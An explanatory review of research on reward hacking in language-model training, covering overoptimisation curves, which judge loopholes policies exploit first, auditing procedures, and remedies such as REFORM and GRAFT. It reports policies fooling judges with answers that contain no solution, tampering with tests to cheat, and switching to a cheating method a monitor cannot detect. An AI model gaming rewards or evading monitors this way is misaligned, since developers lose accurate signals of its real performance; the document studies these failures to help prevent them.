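Reward hacking occurs when a reward model scores some bad answers too highly and a policy learns to produce them. Researchers have mostly measured how far a policy can be optimized against a scalar model before the errors outweigh the gains, and they have recently begun to predict which of a generative judge's errors a policy will exploit first.

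### The overoptimisation curve

In 2022, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows a simple curve as optimisation moves a policy away from its starting point. They measured this distance with the KL divergence, which takes answers from the new policy and averages the logarithm of how much more probable they have become. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score is

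best-of-N sampling: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α reflects the benefit of optimising and β how fast the reward model's errors eat into it. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. With best-of-N sampling, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. By the time d reaches 5, the gain is back to zero.

The formulas are fits to data and are not derived from a theory. Still, Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

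Larger reward models reached higher peaks, and so did reward models with more training data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, though, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing. The policy's size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning produces far more divergence than best-of-N sampling, so a safe divergence limit for one method may be wrong for the other.

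Random noise can't easily explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the reward model's score is the true quality plus noise, and both have normal distributions with the same variance. Choosing answers with high scores then partly means choosing answers whose scores the noise happened to raise. Only half of any gain in the score would be real, but the gold score would still keep rising. The observed fall means that the noise has a different distribution or that the policy is finding systematic errors.

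### How much optimisation the labels can support

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean formula for the effect of more training data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, proposes one:

best possible gain ≈ constant × √min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence the policy may use. The argument treats optimisation as choosing the best of a set of answers. If true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of m answers is on average about σ√(2 log m) above the mean. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, so the labels can't support a gain of more than about σ√(2 log 2M). The divergence limit separately caps the gain at σ√(2K), and the lower cap applies.

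The law implies that extra labels help very little. Going from 100,000 to 200,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 3%. It also implies that a builder with few labels should allow less divergence, because further optimisation brings no real gain once the divergence K passes roughly log M. The useful limit may be lower still, because each comparison is relevant to only some prompts.

To test the law, the researchers trained scalar reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They used each model to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score each model reached. The curve a + b√log M explained 97–99% of the variation in these peaks, and 95–96% when simulated noise had flipped a third of the labels. A straight line in M explained only about half. Plain log M fit almost as well as √log M for the smallest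 model, and slightly better with noisy labels, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

The law gives a ceiling on the gain but doesn't predict when the gold score will fall. The proof that a policy can approach the ceiling assumes an ideal reward model, whose score is the expected true reward given all the comparisons. Optimising against such a model never lowers the average true reward. Reward hacking happens because trained networks fall short of this ideal, and the law doesn't account for that shortfall. The law is also untested on policies trained with reinforcement learning, because the experiments only chose or reweighted answers from a fixed policy.

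### Training on comparisons and ratings together

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* reports that training on ratings of several qualities can make a scalar reward model harder to exploit. Its model has two output layers on one shared network. The first gives a single score and learns from comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. The second predicts HelpSteer2's ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, and learns with a squared-error loss. Training minimises the sum of the two losses. After training, the first layer's score can be used alone, so the model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary scalar reward model.

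To test on unfamiliar data, the researchers trained 2-billion-parameter reward models on one collection and optimised the policy on prompts from another. With joint training, the gold score kept rising under both PPO and best-of-N sampling. Each of the other methods had trouble with at least one of the two. A reward model with a separate output for length lost gold score during PPO, and one that also learned to generate text lost it in best-of-N sampling. The researchers also averaged the scores of two separate models, one trained on comparisons and one on ratings. This worked under PPO but did worse than the comparison model alone in best-of-N sampling, so sharing the network seems to matter.

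The paper argues that it is hard for a policy to raise several ratings at once with a bad answer. That can't be the full explanation, because the single-score layer resisted hacking about as well on its own. More likely, the ratings teach the shared network to represent differences that the comparisons don't reveal. In this test, the rated answers all came from the comparison data, so the benefit came from extra labels, not extra text.

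The result depends on the base model. When the researchers built the reward models on Mistral 7B, even the ordinary Bradley-Terry model showed no clear hacking on unfamiliar prompts, although joint training still gave higher gold scores. The best-of-N tests also stopped at 405 answers, far short of the range Gao and colleagues covered.

### Which errors a policy finds first

Some judges accept answers that contain no solution at all, but a policy can learn to exploit such an error only if it sometimes writes that kind of answer. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a quantity they call exposure:

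exposure = answers per training step × how often the policy writes the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

The last factor is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. Suppose a training step uses 256 answers, the policy writes one kind of empty answer 1% of the time, and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. The exposure is 256 × 0.01 × 0.6, or about 1.5 rewarded errors per step.

Lyu and colleagues used GRPO to train a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. A judge compared each answer with the correct one and supplied the only reward, while a hidden rule-based checker tracked real correctness. They studied 14 known patterns of empty answer. The original policy wrote these patterns only 19 times in 174,760 answers, too rarely for training to reinforce them. They therefore planted the patterns in a short round of fine-tuning, at rates of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%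 of the examples, and rotated the rates across three starting policies. This let them vary a pattern's frequency without changing how often the judge accepted it.

Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, meaning that wrong answers of one pattern that the judge accepted were up by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row. The first pattern to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only six and the highest frequency in only two. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted just two patterns, one with higher exposure and the other with either higher frequency or a higher false-positive rate. The pattern with higher exposure took hold first in all six.

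In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within the 300 training steps. The pattern in the example, with an exposure of 1.5, would probably have stayed harmless, but if the policy wrote it 1.5% of the time, its exposure would be 2.3, which is above that cut-off. The cut-off may be lower in longer runs, because patterns had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before they took hold, and a longer run could give a rarer pattern enough time. Exposure also predicts only the first takeover. In several runs, the first pattern was later replaced by one that the judge accepted more often.

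Planting patterns makes exploitation look more common than it would normally be, and the three matched runs without planted patterns had no exploitation. The method also needs a list of patterns to measure. It ranks known errors well, but a larger policy may find errors that nobody has listed.

### Why hard prompts are riskier

In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, exploitation happened only on hard problems. GRPO gives a reward more weight when few other answers in the group receive one. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, each accepted answer has an advantage of

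√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

when the standard deviation uses seven in the denominator, as it does in these experiments. If the judge accepts only one of the eight answers, its advantage is 2.47. If it accepts six, each gets 0.54. On a hard problem, where honest attempts usually fail, an empty answer that fools the judge may be the only one with a reward, and training then reinforces it more than four times as strongly.

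On easy problems, training can discourage a pattern that often fools the judge. Rejected answers get negative advantages, so training reinforces a pattern on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 61–67% of all answers to easy problems, so training would discourage a pattern with 60% acceptance. They accepted only 19–23% of answers to hard problems, so training would reinforce the same pattern there. A refined score that accounts for this separated exploited patterns from the rest slightly better than exposure did.

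The easy and hard problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast. If it does, builders who remove easy prompts to avoid unanimous groups face a trade-off. The remaining prompts teach the policy more, but they also give larger rewards to any error the judge misses.

### Does a stronger judge hold out longer?

One of Lyu and colleagues' judges was a version of another with extra training in checking mathematics. The trained version was more accurate, at 97.9% against 93.3%, yet policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and the original in only one. The trained version accepted the two most relevant patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. Ordinary answers almost never take these forms, so accuracy on them is a poor measure of the risk.

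In a second study, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) found that better judges do resist exploitation. Wang trained two small policies on school mathematics with eight judges that saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer, and tested whether hacking depends on the judge's own ability or on the gap between the judge and the policy. If the gap matters most, builders would need a better judge every time the policy improves.

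Before any policy training, Wang measured each judge's ability as the chance that it scores a correct solution above an incorrect one. The outcome measure was the fooled fraction, which is 0 if the judge accepts wrong answers no more often than at the start and 1 if it accepts all of them. The table shows four of the twelve combinations of judge and policy, and its three judges all belong to the Qwen2.5 family.

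| Policy | Judge | Judge's ability | Steps until half fooled | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.5B | 0.74 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 0.5B | 3B | 0.84 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 0.5B | 7B | 0.89 | 192 | 0.37 |
| 1.5B | 7B | 0.87 | 90 | 0.41 |

The most informative comparison is between the second and fourth rows. The 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead over its policy, in both size and measured skill, than the 7-billion one had over the larger policy. If the size of that lead determined how soon a policy exploits its judge, the 3-billion judge should have held out at least as long. But its policy exploited it 3.5 times sooner, and to a greater degree.

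Across the 12 combinations, the fooled fraction had a correlation of −0.69 with the judge's ability and −0.30 with the gap, but Wang had too few combinations to formally separate the two explanations. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the study hardly tests what happens when a policy outgrows its judge. Size alone is also an unreliable guide, since the fooled fraction among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.37 for Qwen to 0.85 for OLMo 2.

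The two studies examined different kinds of error. Wang's policies mostly wrote fluent solutions with a mistake in the set-up or the arithmetic, and a judge better at mathematics will catch more of those. Lyu and colleagues' policies wrote answers containing no mathematics, and skill at judging real solutions doesn't protect against these. Wang's judges also had no special training, so the correlation may not hold for fine-tuned judges.

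### A checking procedure

For the first check, done before policy training, Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 answers from each starting policy, about 5% of the number in one training run, and tested each pattern on the judge with 471 problems. A pattern in 1% of a policy's answers would appear about 40 times in such a sample.

An email to a professor has no correct answer to compare it with, so developers need a substitute for the false-positive rate. They can add a suspected fault, such as a needless apology, to ordinary replies and count how often the reward goes up. A fault that appears in a fifth of the policy's emails and raises the reward slightly more than half the time deserves more attention than one that always raises the reward but appears in one email in 10,000.

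During training, a second evaluator should regularly grade answers to held-out prompts. If the reward rises while the grade stays flat or falls, the policy may be exploiting the reward model. When Wang trained the smaller policy with the 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of held-out answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%.

Measuring quality on the training samples would have hidden this for a while. Over the first 40 steps, the same policy's training samples rose from 24% to 39% accuracy, mostly because the policy gave its most likely answer more consistently. By step 50, randomly sampled answers to held-out problems were 13 points more accurate, but the policy's most likely answers had improved by only 0.4 points. A control run that used the true answers as the reward improved the larger policy's most likely answers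 by 5.4 points.

The second evaluator should come from a different model family and work differently from the judge. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, policies learned to mislead both the judge and the gold evaluator that had helped train it. Someone also has to read the answers. A random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects 5% of answers, and a 64% chance if the fault affects 2%. The best places to look for rarer faults are answers with very high rewards and answers on which the judge and the second evaluator disagree most.

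When the second evaluator's grade starts to fall, the simplest response is to stop training and go back to an earlier saved version of the policy. A penalty for moving away from the reference model doesn't replace this check. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, with no improvement at a given divergence. If the second evaluator was used to choose which version to keep, its grade for that version will be slightly too high, so the final test needs new prompts and preferably human readers.

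A reward model needs a new audit after each error is fixed. Lyu and colleagues twice blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited and repeated the training. Exploitation still occurred through a different pattern, only 10 and 20 steps later.

### Remedies and their limits

A builder can also search for errors automatically and train the reward model on them. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, present a method called REFORM that uses the reward model to find its own mistakes. A policy trained to write preferred answers generates a response one token at a time, choosing among its likely next tokens the ones that lower the reward. This should produce good answers that the reward model underrates. A second policy, trained on reversed preferences and steered towards high rewards, produces bad answers that the model overrates. (The printed formula for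 the first kind adds a token's log-probability to a quantity that the method minimises, which would favour unlikely tokens, so the sign should be negative.)

Pathmanathan and Huang kept the answers that reversed the reward model's ranking of the original pair, added them to the training data in the correct order, and retrained the model. The additions enlarged the dataset by about 10%. On average, the retrained models lost less accuracy when another language model padded the test answers, repeated phrases or misspelled words, but they did slightly worse with unusual capitalisation. Accuracy on unchanged pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. Both drops are within the sampling error for 512 test pairs.

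The policies trained with the repaired reward models were as good as before or slightly better, according to a language model that rated how harmful their answers were. The main results show that REFORM makes a reward model more robust to certain changes in wording. They don't show that it delays reward hacking, because they don't track a gold score as optimisation increases. Pathmanathan and Huang say that the method can't find every failure.

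Another common remedy is a monitor that flags suspicious answers so that training can penalise them. This makes the monitor part of the reward, so the policy can learn to avoid detection. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that a monitor that works early in training may therefore stop detecting bad behaviour later.

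In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose an alternative, GRAFT, that leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor to decide which part of the network learns from each answer. They add two small sets of new parameters to a frozen language model. Ordinary answers update both sets, while flagged answers update only the second, which the developer deletes after training. They hope the second set will learn the cheating behavior, including kinds of cheating that the monitor misses.

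In the main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model solved arithmetic puzzles in code and could cheat by tampering with the test or the problem. The monitor recognised only one way of cheating. When flagged answers were penalised, the model switched to another way and used it on about 26% of its answers, so a developer relying on the monitor would have seen no cheating. With GRAFT, cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero after the researchers deleted the second set, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When both sets were trained on every answer, deleting one still left cheating at about 22%.

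This experiment is a weaker test of undetected cheating than it appears. The model already earned full rewards from the kind of cheating the monitor recognised, so other kinds could add little to its reward, and the undetected kinds never became common during training. Experiments with a much smaller model are more convincing, because in some of them undetected cheating occurred throughout training and GRAFT still reduced it.

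GRAFT can fail if the model learns detected and undetected cheating separately, or if it cheats so often that it never practises the real task. It can also remove useful skills that ended up in the deleted parameters. In their reinforcement learning experiments, Ward and colleagues used simple rules with deliberate blind spots as monitors, and did not test a language model in that role. The method is still unproven for tasks such as writing emails, where no rule can recognise most faults.

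### Have ordinal labels or rewards reduced hacking?

A direct test would train two reward models on the same answers, one with binary labels and one with ordinal labels, and compare the gold score as a policy optimises against each. None of the studies of ordinal labels described here does this. Afsharrad and colleagues measured only the reward model's accuracy and the size of its errors, and the smaller errors may partly reflect smaller scores. Liu, Pan and colleagues also measured accuracy without training a policy. Joint training on comparisons and ratings is the closest evidence, but it treats the ratings as evenly spaced numbers and covers several qualities at once, so it can't isolate the effect of an ordinal scale.

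Ordinal regression may help somewhat because, unlike the plain Bradley-Terry loss, it can narrow a score gap that is too large for its label, except when the label is "much better".

Accuracy may also matter most at the top of the range. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue from a theoretical analysis that overoptimisation comes mainly from rewards that don't distinguish excellent answers from merely great ones. A finer scale helps with this only if annotators see pairs of very good answers, which the starting policy rarely produces. If every "much better" pair compares a good email with a poor one, the reward model learns little about how to rank two good ones. Collecting comparisons between strong answers might therefore help more than adding levels to the scale, even if the labels stay binary.

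It is clearer why ordinal rewards would help. Suppose three honest replies to the professor deserve scores of 6, 7 and 8, and the reward model mistakenly gives a fourth, bad reply a 30. The table compares the GRPO advantages computed from the raw scores with those computed from the number of other replies each reply beats.

| Reply | Score | Advantage from scores | Advantage from wins |
|---|---|---|---|
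| Honest | 6 | −0.68 | −1.34 |
| Honest | 7 | −0.58 | −0.45 |
| Honest | 8 | −0.48 | +0.45 |
| Exploit | 30 | +1.73 | +1.34 |

With raw scores, the exploit raises the average so much that training discourages all three honest replies. Using win counts instead limits the effect of the exploit's inflated score, so the best honest reply still gets a positive advantage. But win counts don't correct the order. The exploit still ranks first, so training still reinforces it, though less strongly.

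The experiments with ordinal rewards don't show how much this helps in practice. The gains from win rates in *Tournament-GRPO* and from rankings in *RRC* could be due to less hacking or to a more informative reward.
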